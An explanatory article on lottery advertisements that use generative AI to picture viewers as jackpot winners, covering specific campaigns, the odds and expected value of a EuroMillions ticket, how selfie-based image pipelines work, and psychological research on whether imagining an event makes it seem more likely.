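# AI-generated images of the viewer in advertising for gambling and other high-risk products

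## Lottery advertisements that show the viewer as a winner

Some lotteries now use generative AI, which makes new pictures from written instructions or other pictures, to show people the life a jackpot could buy. In a few of these campaigns, a player takes a selfie and the phone then shows them on a beach in Fiji or at dinner in New York. The state lotteries of New York and Washington and the operator of the UK National Lottery have all tried some version of this. The latest British campaign began in July 2026.

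Gambling is the main example of a high-risk product, one whose ordinary use can seriously harm the buyer's finances or health. Speculative trading and cosmetic surgery are others. An image of the viewer winning the lottery makes the prize vivid without changing the odds, so the viewer might overestimate their chance of winning or buy tickets they would otherwise have skipped. They might also just enjoy the daydream and move on. Researchers have hardly tested such images on gamblers, so most of the evidence on which of these happens comes from related research, such as experiments on imagined events and on advertisements that show the viewer's own face.

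Lottery advertisements encouraged people to imagine winning long before generative AI. Lottery Daily's *New York launches ‘Can you Imagine?’ marketing campaign* (2026) lists "hey, you never know" and "all you need is a dollar and a dream" among the New York Lottery's past taglines. In its entry for an advertising festival, Cannes Lions' *New York Lottery* (2014), the agency DDB New York wrote that it wanted an earlier campaign to get people "to put themselves in the shoes of a New York Lottery winner". The marketers behind a EuroMillions campaign in *The Guardian* wrote in a case study for Newsworks, which promotes advertising in British newspapers, that people were playing in order to imagine and that "the fantasy was the product". Generative AI lets advertisers do part of this imagining for each viewer, which older campaigns left to the audience.

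### Three degrees of personalisation

How personal such a picture gets depends on what the advertiser knows or asks.

In the least personalized form, the advertiser designs one image for everyone in a group, as in New York's 2026 lottery campaign "Can You Imagine?". According to MediaPost's *McCann NY Connects New York Lottery Platform To Younger Demos*, the agency McCann New York aimed the campaign at younger adults, with two 30-second films and nine photographs of everyday moments that turn surreal. The coverage does not mention AI, and this method does not require it, though AI can make the image cheaper to produce.

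In a more personal version, the advertiser asks someone what they would do with the money, and an AI model generates a picture of the answer, such as a houseboat. The picture need not show anyone's face. It is a personalised generative image, meaning a picture that an AI model makes for one person from that person's data, wishes or photograph.

The most personal version is the self-depicting image, in which the viewer appears, usually by way of a selfie.

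These degrees do not follow a strict order. A lens that puts any face into the same few holiday scenes uses more intimate data than a typed wish does, but the scenes may have nothing to do with what the player wants. A picture can also combine the two by putting the player's face in the player's own fantasy, which an ordinary phone app could do by 2026.

### What the ticket is worth

The EuroMillions draw of 26 September 2025 is a convenient case for the arithmetic, because one of the self-depicting campaigns promoted it. A EuroMillions player picks five numbers from 50 and two "Lucky Stars" from 12, and wins the jackpot by matching all seven. The number of possible tickets is

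$$\binom{50}{5}\times\binom{12}{2} = 2{,}118{,}760 \times 66 = 139{,}838{,}160,$$

so one ticket has a chance of about 1 in 139.8 million. Someone who bought a single ticket for each of two draws a week would wait, on average, about 1.3 million years for a jackpot.

The expected value of a bet is its average return: multiply each prize by its probability and add the results. Take only the jackpot, which the operator estimated at £107 million, and ignore both the smaller prizes and the chance of having to share. Then

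$$\frac{£107{,}000{,}000}{139{,}838{,}160} \approx £0.77.$$

The ticket cost £2.50, of which the jackpot returned about 77p on average. The jackpot would have had to reach roughly £350 million to cover the ticket price by itself. Press estimates of the prize differed a little, and *EuroMillions National Lottery jackpot worth £113million rolled over after no one wins* (Bunn, 2025) gave the higher figure of £113 million, which raises the jackpot's contribution to about 81p. Smaller prizes increase the ticket's true expected value, while the chance of sharing the jackpot reduces it.

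An average of 77p is also a slightly odd description of the experience, since almost every ticket returns nothing from the jackpot and occasionally one returns a fortune. A picture of the winner's holiday shows the result of that one ticket and gives no information about the other 139.8 million combinations. Putting the buyer's face in the picture changes neither the prize nor the probability in the calculation above. If the picture has an effect, it must have another source, perhaps the pleasure of looking at it or a change in the viewer's judged likelihood of winning (how probable the viewer thinks a win is).

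### How a selfie becomes an advertisement

The companies have disclosed the outer steps of the process but very little about the inner ones. Washington's Lottery did not answer when a reporter asked which models and outside suppliers it had used, according to Ars Technica's *After AI-generated porn report, Washington Lottery pulls down interactive web app* (2024). Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, calls its technology proprietary in *Introducing Sponsored AI Lenses* (2025), which announced the advertising format that EuroMillions later used. Any description of the inner steps therefore has to rely on published research on the same task, and any given campaign may have used a different method.

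These advertisements use a photograph of the viewer. Visitors to the Washington's Lottery site threw a digital dart at a board of dream holidays, then uploaded a headshot or took one on the spot, according to *Washington’s Lottery forced to pull site after creating AI porn* (Rantz, 2024). On Snapchat, the user opens a "lens", a camera effect, and takes a selfie. Snap told the news site TechCrunch that it then analyses the face to fit it into the scene, according to a report that appears in BusinessGhana's *Snapchat rolls out Sponsored AI Lenses for brands*.

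Next the software has to turn the face into numbers that an image model can use. Early methods retrained part of the model on pictures of each new person, which is impractical for an advertisement that must work for anyone who opens it. Newer methods use an encoder, a network that has already learned to describe faces and can process a new one in a single pass. Garibi, Kamenetsky and colleagues (2026) explain a common design in *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models*. An image encoder first converts the photograph into a grid of features, with $d$ numbers at each of $H \times W$ positions. A second network, called a Q-Former, then condenses the grid. It has $N$ learned queries, and for each query it computes a weighted mixture of the grid's features, giving the most weight to the positions that best match the query. This produces $N$ short lists of numbers, called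 "identity tokens", which together represent the person.

The tokens divide up the face to a surprising extent. Garibi and colleagues mapped three of the queries and found that one concentrated on the eyes, another on the nose and another on the lips in both faces they displayed.

Besides the player's face, the model needs a written instruction, or prompt, describing the scene, which in an advertisement the brand usually writes in advance. Brands settle the prompts, themes and poses with Snap's production team, and one lens can hold up to ten transformations, according to AdExchanger's *Snap’s New Generative AI Ad Format Emphasizes Engagement Over Scale*. A research system called Arc2Face uses the simplest kind of template, a fixed prompt with a slot where the software inserts the encoded face. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) describes Arc2Face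 and several related systems, some of which use encoders from face-recognition software.

The picture itself typically comes from a diffusion model. Such a model starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps until an image remains, with the prompt and the encoded face both steering each step. To keep the likeness, developers can check the output against the input. In the method of *Face inpainting with Identity Preserving Latent Diffusion Models* (2026), the finished image goes back through the same face-recognition encoder that processed the original, and training pushes the two descriptions together. If $e_s$ is the list of numbers for the source photograph and $e_g$ the list for the generated one, a usual measure of their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them,

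$$\cos\theta = \frac{e_s \cdot e_g}{\lVert e_s\rVert\,\lVert e_g\rVert},$$

which equals 1 when the two lists point the same way.

*Training for Identity, Inference for Controllability* (2025) describes a trade-off between preserving a person's likeness and following the prompt. Methods that feed the face in through extra layers of the network tend to follow the prompt less faithfully, while methods that fold the face into the text of the prompt follow it well but lose some of the resemblance. A lottery advertisement meant to show the player on a beach could therefore pair a close likeness with a poor beach, or show someone on the beach who only vaguely resembles the player.

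There is one more thing that an encoded face allows. Garibi and colleagues changed the tokens themselves, and the change then carried over into every later picture of that person. They could blend person A towards person B by computing

$$z = (1-\beta)\,z_A + \beta\,z_B, \qquad 0<\beta<1,$$

for the whole face or only for the tokens behind, say, the eyebrows. They could also add freckles or a beard, or alter a nose. Part of their motive was that users often find generated pictures of themselves unlike how they see themselves or wish to look. An advertiser could use the same operation to make every player a little better-looking in the winning scene. No lottery has reported doing so.

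A safety filter should catch pictures that break the rules before the player sees them. Developers can screen the prompt, the finished image, or both, but these filters can miss unsafe images. Ars Technica noted research in which well-known image models with built-in filters still produced unsafe pictures from problematic prompts a significant minority of the time. A preset prompt keeps users from typing something obscene, but the model still determines what the person in the picture is wearing.

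AdExchanger reported that Snapchat's sponsored AI lenses launched as part of a "takeover", which makes a brand's lens the first camera advertisement that every user sees over 24 hours, in a menu that about 300 million people use each day. Snap advertises 25–45% more impressions (single showings of an advertisement) in a day for brands that take this position. That figure comes from internal data from July 2024, some months before Snap began testing the AI format with advertisers, so the gain must come from the placement rather than from personalised pictures. Snap also claims, based on internal data from November 2024 to January 2025, that users spent longer with AI lenses than with standard ones. The two brands it names are Uber and Tinder.

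Players can then send the picture to friends, which gives the advertiser views it did not pay for. Snapchat claimed in a case study, *Illinois Lottery boosts brand awareness and purchase intent with Snapchat*, that 1.05% of users shared an earlier lottery lens, a virtual scratch card from the 2021 holiday season, and that this produced more than 200,000 extra impressions. People are presumably more tempted to share a picture of themselves than a scratch card, though nobody has published that comparison for a lottery. Sharing also weakens any age limit on the advertisement, because players can save the picture from an adults-only lens and send it to minors.

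The company's terms determine what happens to the photograph afterwards. Snap tells users that it may improve its models using what they submit to its generative features and what those features produce, and that both people and machines may review this material. It also says that its lenses detect a face without identifying whose it is, and that it adds a small ghost-and-sparkles mark to AI pictures when users save or export them.

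Snap has gone further with a separate feature, My Selfie, which lets users and their friends generate pictures of one another. 404 Media's *Snapchat Reserves the Right to Use AI-Generated Images of Your Face* reported that a setting called "See My Selfie in Ads" was on by default when reporters tested the feature. Malwarebytes' *Snapchat wants to put your AI generated face in its ads* (2024) reprinted a statement in which a Snap spokesperson confirmed that the terms reserve the right to offer such advertising in the future. Unlike a lens, which users choose to apply, such an advertisement could show users their own face when they open the app, without their having asked for the picture.

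A company that deletes the viewer's selfie but keeps the numbers encoding the face still holds something close to a portrait, because Arc2Face can draw a recognisable face from those numbers alone. The press reports on Washington's campaign do not record what its developers kept.

### New York's "Picture a Win"

For their "Picture a Win" campaign, the New York Lottery and McCann New York asked New Yorkers what they would do with the jackpot, used AI to illustrate the answers, and showed the pictures on social media and digital billboards. The campaign won a bronze Effie Award for marketing effectiveness in 2024.

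In Effie's *Picture a Win* (2024), the campaign's makers wrote that people were not playing "because they didn't believe it was winnable". The campaign was meant to help people imagine themselves as winners "so they could believe winning was possible". Few advertisers state the intended psychological effect so plainly in writing.

"Winnable" can mean either that people do win or that the viewer will win, though. Some people may suspect that nobody ever wins or that the game is rigged. That belief is false, and showing that real people win corrects it. Others may think that they themselves will not win the jackpot. For any one ticket they are almost certainly right, so a campaign that changed their minds would make their beliefs less accurate. The summary conflates these two beliefs. According to the summary, the campaign made New Yorkers believe "real people win", which fits correcting the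 false belief, but the campaign's method was to have people picture *themselves* winning, which is not an obvious way to convince them that prizes exist.

"Picture a Win" used generative AI to make personalised images, but judging by the published descriptions, players did not appear in them. The Effie summary describes bringing people's dreams to life but doesn't mention selfies or faces. The trade site LBB, in *The New York Lottery Spotlights How New Yorkers Encounter the Unbelievable*, wrote only that the campaign used AI to help players picture their jackpot fantasies.

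According to the award entry, people played more often and the campaign contributed to extra sales. The entry is the only source for both claims, and it was written to compete for a prize. The public summary gives no figures and no comparison with people who had not seen the pictures. Lottery sales also rise and fall with the size of the jackpot, so even a real increase during the campaign would be hard to attribute to the images.

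### Washington's "Test Drive a Win"

Washington's Lottery used an AI app called "Test Drive a Win" to show players images of themselves as winners. It launched in early March 2024 as part of a campaign by the agency VML Seattle, according to PetaPixel's *Washington’s Lottery Shuts Down AI App After It Generated Topless Photo*. Secret Level supplied the AI platform, according to *See yourself running with bulls or chilling with giraffes*, on the small blog Lotto Life. At the same time, the campaign used AI in television commercials that showed other people travelling the globe.

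The stated purpose was to let people see what a big win could look like. The holidays on the dartboard were things a winner might buy, not prizes. For the picture to come true, a player would have to win and then spend the money on a holiday with sharks.

Washington's Lottery ended the campaign after a complaint about one of the site's images. On 30 March a 50-year-old woman from Tumwater, whom the reports call Megan, landed on the "swim with the sharks" holiday and took a photo of her face through the site. She told the Seattle radio host Jason Rantz that one of the resulting pictures showed her smiling and topless on a bed, in a room full of fish, with the lottery's logo in the corner. Rantz could not authenticate the image. The lottery said it had not seen the image but confirmed that it had received the report. It took the site down on Tuesday 2 April, about three hours after Rantz's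 inquiry by his account. The lottery said it had heard of the problem earlier in the week, had its developers check the settings, and was "comfortable" with them, but closed the site anyway out of caution. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the case as Incident 662, *Washington State's Lottery AI Site Reportedly Generates Inappropriate User Image*.

Before launch, the lottery and the developers had agreed on rules, including one that people in the pictures be fully clothed. The lottery told Ars Technica that the site had made "thousands" of inoffensive images in over a month. Neither report records whether anyone had checked those images or whether the lottery had just received no other complaints. If 1 image in 5,000 were offensive, a state lottery's web page could run for weeks and embarrass one person, while a lens that a million people used in a day would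 produce 200 such pictures.

The only result the lottery gave in these reports is the number of images, which measures use but does not show whether anyone who saw themselves on holiday bought a ticket.

### The EuroMillions lens and its successors

Allwyn, which operates the UK National Lottery, brought the idea to Snapchat in September 2025. It launched an AI lens with the media agency Hearts & Science ahead of the draw on the 26th. Players took a selfie and saw themselves in New York, Fiji, Tokyo, Cape Town, Honolulu, Miami, Rome, Vancouver Island, the Philippines or Australia. The lens had ten locations, the maximum number of scenes a sponsored lens could hold when Snap launched the format.

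Unlike Washington's holidays, these could be won, as the draw included ten luxury round-the-world trips as well as the jackpot. Allwyn's social media manager, Helen Nash, said the lens let players "visualise themselves enjoying once-in-a-lifetime experiences", according to Ads of the World's *New EuroMillions activation focuses on luxury through Snapchat AI Lens*. An image of the player standing in Fiji therefore represented the prize more accurately than Washington's images did, but it gave no more information about the chance of winning. With ten trips and $N$ equal entries, the chance per entry is $10/N$. If ten million entries had been eligible (an invented number, to show the scale), each would have had a one-in-a-million chance of winning a trip, which is far better than the jackpot odds but still very small.

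In one announcement, Allwyn said that it targeted the lens precisely at over-18s and that the "First Lens" position put the lens in front of every Snapchat user. These statements cannot both be literally true. Most likely, "every" meant every user whom Snapchat had recorded as an adult. The wording matters because lottery advertising codes protect minors and limit what operators may imply about winning.

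Hearts & Science called Allwyn the first brand to use the AI lens technology in a UK advertising campaign, and adobo Magazine used the claim as its headline, *EuroMillions, Snapchat launch UK’s first AI lens ad campaign*. The announcement came out before the draw and includes no results, such as the number of people who used the lens.

A sequel for Lotto, the National Lottery's older domestic game, was promised for early 2026. The only campaign that can be traced is Lotto's relaunch in June, for which Allwyn announced "bespoke Snapchat lenses" among many other promotions. Creative Salon's *Allwyn and Lotto Change Up The Game With An Extra Chance* (2026) does not specify whether those lenses used generative AI or the player's face, so the relaunch cannot count as a confirmed self-depicting campaign. Its main message was about odds. The new rules raised the chance of winning any prize from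 1 in 9.3 to 1 in 4.9, though many of those prizes are small.

Allwyn's July 2026 campaign for the British launch of Powerball, a game with very large rolling jackpots, used the slogan "What Would You Do With Powerball Money?" According to Creative Salon's *Allwyn's Powerball Asks 'What Would You Do?' In UK Debut* (2026), Allwyn arranged for Snapchat influencers to put the question to their followers and illustrate the answers with Snapchat's Imagine Lens. The stated aim was to help users visualise how a win could transform their lives and communities.

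The Imagine Lens alters the user's photo to match any request they type, whereas the EuroMillions lens has a fixed menu of scenes, as TechRadar's *Snapchat’s new AI Imagine Lens lets you become whoever you can describe* explained. Snap first limited the lens to paying subscribers. In October 2025 it began opening it to everyone in the United States and named the UK among the next countries, according to eWeek's *Snapchat Expands AI ‘Imagine Lens’ to All Users in US* (2025). A follower who answers the Powerball question through the lens can therefore get an image personalised with both their own wish and their own face. If the influencer types in the answer instead, the face may well be the influencer's. The announcement allows for either, and Allwyn gave no figures for how many people would see themselves.

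## How imagining an event changes its judged likelihood

A player who answers the Powerball question with a picture has briefly imagined winning. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how imagining an event affects its judged likelihood. They ask people to imagine an election result, an illness or a meeting with a friend, and then to rate how likely or plausible it is. Imagining the event often raises the ratings, but usually only modestly, and for some kinds of event not at all. Nearly all of the events studied had no known odds, unlike a lottery win, whose odds are published.

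### Judging by what comes to mind

People seldom have statistics to hand when they judge how likely an event is. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a shortcut people use instead, the availability heuristic, in which they judge an event more likely because examples of it come to mind easily. The shortcut often works because common events tend to be easier to recall, but it misleads when an event comes to mind easily for another reason, such as a week of news coverage. Imagining an event could have the same effect. Someone who has just pictured an event can picture it again more easily, and may mistake that ease for a sign that the event is likely.

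*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) tested whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely, shortly before the 1976 American presidential election. In the first experiment, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated it as more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. In the second, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season more often predicted that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, a prestigious end-of-season match, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. These two results are hard to reconcile, since a team earns its invitation by winning games. Perhaps a bowl game is easier to picture than a season's record because it is a single scene.

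Carroll also asked some of the students to both imagine the event and explain how it might come about. They gave much the same answers as those who only imagined it. Earlier researchers had thought that explaining produced the effect, because a person who explains an event builds a chain of causes leading up to it. If Carroll's result holds more widely, a picture of a lottery player on the beach would make winning seem about as likely as one that also showed the player's seven numbers matching.

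Other experiments tested events in people's own lives rather than public events. In one, by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, participants imagined winning a contest or being arrested. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, found that imagining a disease with easily pictured symptoms made people think they were more likely to catch it, while trying to imagine one with obscure symptoms made them think it less likely. This is consistent with people judging likelihood by how easily they can imagine an event. Thinking about an event is therefore not enough to raise its judged likelihood, and an advertiser who asks people to imagine something they cannot picture might even put them off.

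### What else changes when people imagine

Imagining an event makes it easier to bring to mind. It also adds detail to the mental picture, may stir up emotion, and keeps the person from thinking about other outcomes. Any of these effects could raise the event's judged likelihood, and an experiment that only compares people who imagined the event with people who did not cannot show which of them is responsible.

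*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed the experiments and attributed the effect mainly to people neglecting the alternatives. Koehler argued that to imagine or explain an event, people temporarily assume it is true and check how well it accounts for what they know. As they do, they frame the problem around that possibility, look for evidence that bears on it, and interpret the evidence in its light. They then become more confident in the event and less confident in the alternatives. If Koehler is right, any task that makes people treat a possibility as true should have the same effect, even without a mental picture. Hirt and Markman, later discussing the same research, noted that merely naming an outcome for people to think about makes it seem more likely to them. *Simulation does not just inform choice, it changes choice* (Enz and Tamir, 2023) also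 described the effect as relative, with an imagined future becoming more plausible and easier to call to mind than futures the person has not imagined.

Both theories explain the election experiment. According to availability, a student who has pictured Carter's victory can easily picture it again. According to Koehler's theory, the student has also spent a few minutes not thinking about Ford's. The obscure disease seems to be better evidence for availability, but Koehler's theory can probably explain it too, because someone who assumes something is true and then cannot make it fit may well conclude that it is false.

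The theories suggest different remedies for a misleading advertisement. If people overestimate the chance of a win because they are not considering the alternatives, a second picture of the same player with a losing ticket should undo much of the effect. The second picture might help less if they overestimate it because the win comes to mind easily, since the win would still come to mind as easily as before. No lottery has published such a comparison, and advertisers have little reason to run one.

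### Repetition and emotion

People often see the same advertisement, or have the same daydream, more than once. In 1983 the psychologist Craig Anderson found that the more often people imagined doing something, such as donating blood, the more they expected to do it. But he had told them to imagine a different occasion each time. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) examined what happens when people imagine the same scene repeatedly.

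The 30 participants, students at Boston University, first listed 110 people they knew, 110 places they had been to and 110 familiar objects. The researchers randomly combined these into sets of one person, one place and one object so that the scenes would be new. A student might have to imagine an encounter with a particular cousin at a particular ballpark, involving a phone. A week later, the students spent 12.5 seconds imagining each of 90 such scenes, set within the next five years. They imagined a third of them as positive, a third as negative and a third as neutral. The next day they imagined half of the scenes three more times. After a short break, they imagined all 90 once more and rated each from 1 (very implausible) to 5 (very plausible). By then they had imagined each scene either once or four times that day.

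| Kind of event | Plausibility after one imagining that day | Plausibility after four |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The rises for positive and negative events were statistically reliable, but the small rise for neutral events was not. Emotional events started lower than neutral ones and reached about the same level after four imaginings. Even then, the average rating was below 3, the middle of the scale, so the students still leaned slightly towards calling these scenes implausible.

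Szpunar and Schacter also found that the students whose plausibility ratings rose the most tended to report larger increases in arousal (a correlation of 0.59), ease of imagining (0.42) and detail (0.38). With 30 people, the differences between these three figures mean very little. The correlations also do not show which of the changes, if any, made the scenes seem more plausible. They do suggest that ease may not be the whole explanation, and they give some reason to expect a stronger effect from an exciting picture, such as one of the viewer winning a jackpot, than from a dull one.

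The basic result has been found again at least once in the same line of research, in the brain-scanning study *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*. Its 22 participants gave frequently imagined events an average plausibility of 2.93 and rarely imagined ones 2.60. In *Coming to Grips With the Past* (2013), De Brigard and colleagues found the opposite effect for past events. When people repeatedly imagined how something that had already happened might have gone differently, the alternative came to seem less plausible. This reversal could apply to a lottery player's daydreams about last week's draw, but not to daydreams about next week's.

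Participants in such experiments might also guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. Szpunar and Schacter guarded against this by presenting the task as a memory test, and interviews afterwards indicated that the disguise had worked. The concern extends to other studies because earlier research had measured expectations about the future only through self-reports, as *The implicit power of positive thinking* (2024) pointed out.

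### Where imagining makes no difference

Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023), in *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events*, suspected that the effect of repeatedly imagining an event depends on what people already know about their own lives. But repetition makes factual statements seem truer even when people know better. In one experiment, participants who had repeatedly read that the earth is a perfect square still called it false, but less firmly than at first. Repeatedly imagining an event might likewise increase belief in it even when it conflicts with what people know about their lives.

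Repeatedly imagining an event did not strengthen people's belief that it would happen. In the first experiment, 32 young adults chose from a list of 46 everyday events, such as a museum visit or a bike ride. They picked five that fitted their plans for the coming month and five that did not, and imagined each of the ten on three occasions. The scenes became more detailed and took less time to construct, but belief that the events would happen, rated on a seven-point scale, did not change. The results were more probable if repetition had no effect than if it had one, by a factor of about 11 for events that fitted people's plans and about seven for those that did not.

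In the second experiment, 69 people thought of five events that they were sure would happen within a month and five that they were unsure about. Repetition again had no effect on belief in the events they were sure of. For the uncertain events, the odds of a higher belief rating were 1.75 times as great at the third imagining as at the first. Repetition no longer predicted belief after the researchers controlled for how easy to imagine or how detailed the scenes had become, which is consistent with ease and detail explaining the effect. But added detail is not sufficient, since the scenes in the first experiment also became more detailed without belief increasing. In a commentary on a 2025 paper, D'Argembeau argued that belief in a future personal event depends mainly on whether it fits what people know about themselves.

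A jackpot is hard to place in any one of these groups. Winning contradicts nothing in a player's diary, so it is not implausible in the way a bike ride is for someone who owns no bike. A ticket holder might count it among the things that may or may not happen, the group for which imagining raised belief. Someone who thinks winning is out of the question is more like the participants who imagined implausible events, and three rounds of imagining did not change their belief. The makers of New York's "Picture a Win" had such people in mind. If the same pattern holds for lotteries, their pictures would have raised belief least among the people they most wanted to persuade. Personalisation might not help much either. A picture of the player's own dream houseboat fits the player's life better than a stock photograph of a yacht, but the obstacle to getting the houseboat is the odds of winning.

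A null result on terrorism points to a further limit. In *A Terrible Future*, Bø and Wolff (2019) preregistered their hypothesis and analysis plan, recording both before they collected any data. They divided 277 people, many of them students at the University of Bergen, into four groups. One group imagined being in a restaurant on a future holiday abroad and suddenly hearing explosions and gunfire. The second imagined that this had happened on a past holiday. The third thought of three examples of possible terror attacks in a general way, and the fourth did no task. Everyone then rated the risk of six kinds of attack abroad from 1 to 7.

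Participants who imagined themselves in a future attack gave an average rating of 2.67, compared with 2.64 for those who did no task. Those who thought about terrorism in general terms gave the highest average, 3.05, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Poor imagining does not seem to explain this result, because participants who pictured the restaurant rated their thoughts as more vivid than those who thought in general terms did (5.56 against 4.49 on a seven-point scale). The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but possibly not a small one.

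Bø and Wolff suggested that news reports have already made terror attacks so easy to picture that imagining one more has no further effect. They also asked about "risk", which people may judge mostly by how bad an event would be, with little attention to its probability. The first explanation matters more for lotteries, because people have seen decades of advertisements with beaches and oversized cheques. If winning is already as vivid to them as a terror attack, another picture may do little to change their beliefs unless it shows something new, such as their own face.

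Hallford, Cheung and colleagues (2022), in *Selective effects of focusing on spatial details in episodic future thinking*, reported a similar result for pleasant events, which became more vivid without seeming more likely. Interviewers telephoned 54 people and questioned them for two minutes about each of five positive events that they had chosen themselves. When the questions concerned the layout of the scene, average vividness rose from 6.4 to 7.3 on a nine-point scale, while the average answer to "How likely is it that you will do this activity?" stayed at 7.1. Participants could simply decide to do these activities and already expected to do them, so the likelihood ratings had little room to rise.

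### Generated pictures and stories of a person's own future

In all of these experiments, people imagined the event themselves. Generative AI can show them a finished scene instead, and researchers have begun to test the effects of this, mostly with scenes of disasters.

The closest comparison to the lottery selfie is an image of the viewer's own home under water. WBUR (2021) reported that a research project at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, had built a website called "This Climate Does Not Exist", which added flooding, fire or smog to pictures of users' homes. *ClimateGAN* (2021), the paper on the site's flood model, mentions preliminary results from an experiment conducted with psychologists. Participants who saw a flooded version of their own home were more inclined to see climate change as a real danger to their livelihood, and more willing to act on it. The paper gives no numbers,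 and the result concerns climate change as a threat, not the chance that a given house will flood.

Pictures of disaster can also discourage people from learning about their risk. *Wildfire imagery reduces risk information-seeking among homeowners as property wildfire risk increases* (2022) reports an online experiment in which American homeowners who saw a picture of a burning house sought less information about their risk the more exposed their own property was. By contrast, Botzen, Blasch and Mol found in *After the virtual flood* that participants who had been through a simulated flood in virtual reality invested more in flood protection in a game than a control group did. The extra spending does not show that they thought a flood more likely, because they might only have come to dread it more.

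*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two large preregistered experiments with personalised text. The experiments tested a system in which people write a short story about their own life after some event, while an AI model sets the opening scene from their personal details and suggests how to continue. In the first, 1,007 Americans either used the system to write about cuts to science funding, read an expert's story on the topic, or used the system to write about something unrelated. The second did the same for a cyberattack on satellites, with 894 people. Writing about one's own life made the issue feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread) in the two experiments. Compared with writing about something unrelated, the differences were 0.80 and 0.90.

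In these experiments, "closer" did not mean "more probable". One statement that participants rated, "I can clearly imagine how cuts to scientific funding could affect me, personally", comes close to a direct measure of ease of imagining, which is the starting point of the availability heuristic. The experiments therefore give good evidence that AI can make a person's own future easier to imagine, but they don't show whether people then judge the imagined events to be more likely.

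Participants' comments also show how a generated scene can fail. The science-funding story included a 14-month wait for a specialist, which was the second most common subject of both praise and complaints. Some found it made the story concrete, while others did not believe it. Two people in the satellite experiment objected to false personal details, such as a phone call to an aunt who had died. A lottery picture that shows the player with somebody else's body, or in an obviously fake Fiji, risks the same reaction.

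The other study, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026), did measure likelihood, and its result was the opposite of what an advertiser would want. It gave 1,654 American parents two versions of the year 2050, one in which the public had supported a climate policy and one in which it had rejected it. Some parents read a factual report. Others read letters that GPT-4 wrote as a stranger living in 2050 or as their own child, using the child's real name, age and location. Parents who read the letters viewed the good future more favourably than those who read the report, but thought it less likely. On a seven-point scale, they rated its likelihood 0.42 points lower after the stranger's letters and 0.30 points lower after the child's.

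The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it. They suggested that contrasting futures in a single message might make the good one seem less achievable. But the parents who read the factual report also read about two futures, so the contrast alone cannot explain the gap. Differences in who stayed in each group might also have caused it. The analysis kept only parents who had read both scenarios, which left 659 in the report group and 515 and 480 in the letter groups. The letters also made the future no more vivid than the report did, so they are a weak test of what a convincing picture would do. Even so, they show that people can like a generated future more while believing in it less.

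Studies that show participants a version of themselves have usually measured outcomes other than judged likelihood. In *Future You* (2025), Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had people talk for about seven minutes with an AI-generated older version of themselves, then measured how connected people felt to that future self, how much they trusted it and how persuasive they found it. No participant in these studies looked at a generated picture of something good happening to them and then estimated how likely it was.

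### From a plausible event to a jackpot

An event can be plausible but very improbable, as a lottery win is. People do win the EuroMillions jackpot, so it is plausible that someone will, but the chance for one ticket is about 1 in 139.8 million. Szpunar and Schacter asked about plausibility because they feared that likelihood ratings for the novel events in their study would cluster at the bottom of the scale. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* (2026) offers a definition that suits advertising, in which a future is plausible to the extent that people can imagine it and treat it as something to act on, whatever its calculated probability. D'Argembeau and Garcia Jimenez (2020) likewise described belief in a future event as mostly a feeling, which need not rest on any estimate of its likelihood. The makers of "Picture a Win" wrote that they wanted people to believe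 that winning was *possible*. Taken at their word, they wanted to raise plausibility, which repeated imagining has done in experiments.

Rating scales are also far too coarse to settle what happens to the judged chance of a jackpot. Take the draw of September 2025 again, with its £107 million jackpot and its £2.50 ticket. For a player who bought tickets strictly by expected value and ignored the smaller prizes, the jackpot would cover the price at a chance of

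$$\frac{£2.50}{£107{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{42{,}800{,}000}.$$

Such a player would have to overestimate the chance of winning by a factor of about 3.3, from roughly 0.0000007% to 0.0000023%, for the ticket to look worth buying. Nobody could mark that difference on a five-point scale or a slider from 0 to 100, so a study using either could miss an error large enough to matter to this player. It could also find that a win feels clearly more plausible to people who would still quote the odds correctly. Few people buy tickets by this arithmetic, but the measurement problem remains whatever their reasons are.

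Some evidence suggests that publishing the odds does not fully protect people from this effect. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* (2004), mock jurors read murder cases in which the defendant's DNA matched a sample from the crime scene, along with a statistic on how rare such a match was. Jurors gave more weight to the defendant's claim that the match was a coincidence when the wording of the statistic made it easy to imagine other people who would also match, even where the change in wording should have made no difference. As an illustration, "ten people in a city of ten million" gives the same proportion as "a chance of one in a million", but it brings actual people to mind.

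A lottery advertisement can do something similar by showing winners, and an image of the viewer winning is an especially personal example, though an invented one. The juror study does not show that people misjudge the probability itself. The jurors may have understood the statistic and still given the coincidence more weight, which would be a change in decision weight (the influence a probability has on a choice) and not in judged likelihood. The distinction matters for lotteries because a player with an inflated decision weight could state the odds correctly and still buy the ticket.

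A remaining question is whether looking at a picture of an event counts as imagining it. *Mental Imagery* (Pearson, Naselaris and colleagues, 2015) reviewed evidence that a mental image works like a weak form of perception, with similar patterns of activity in the visual parts of the brain. It also reported that imagining a scene stirs more emotion than thinking about the same content in words. A generated photograph might therefore have the same effect as imagining the scene, only stronger. But the viewer of a photograph doesn't have to construct the scene, and constructing it could be what makes the event feel believable.

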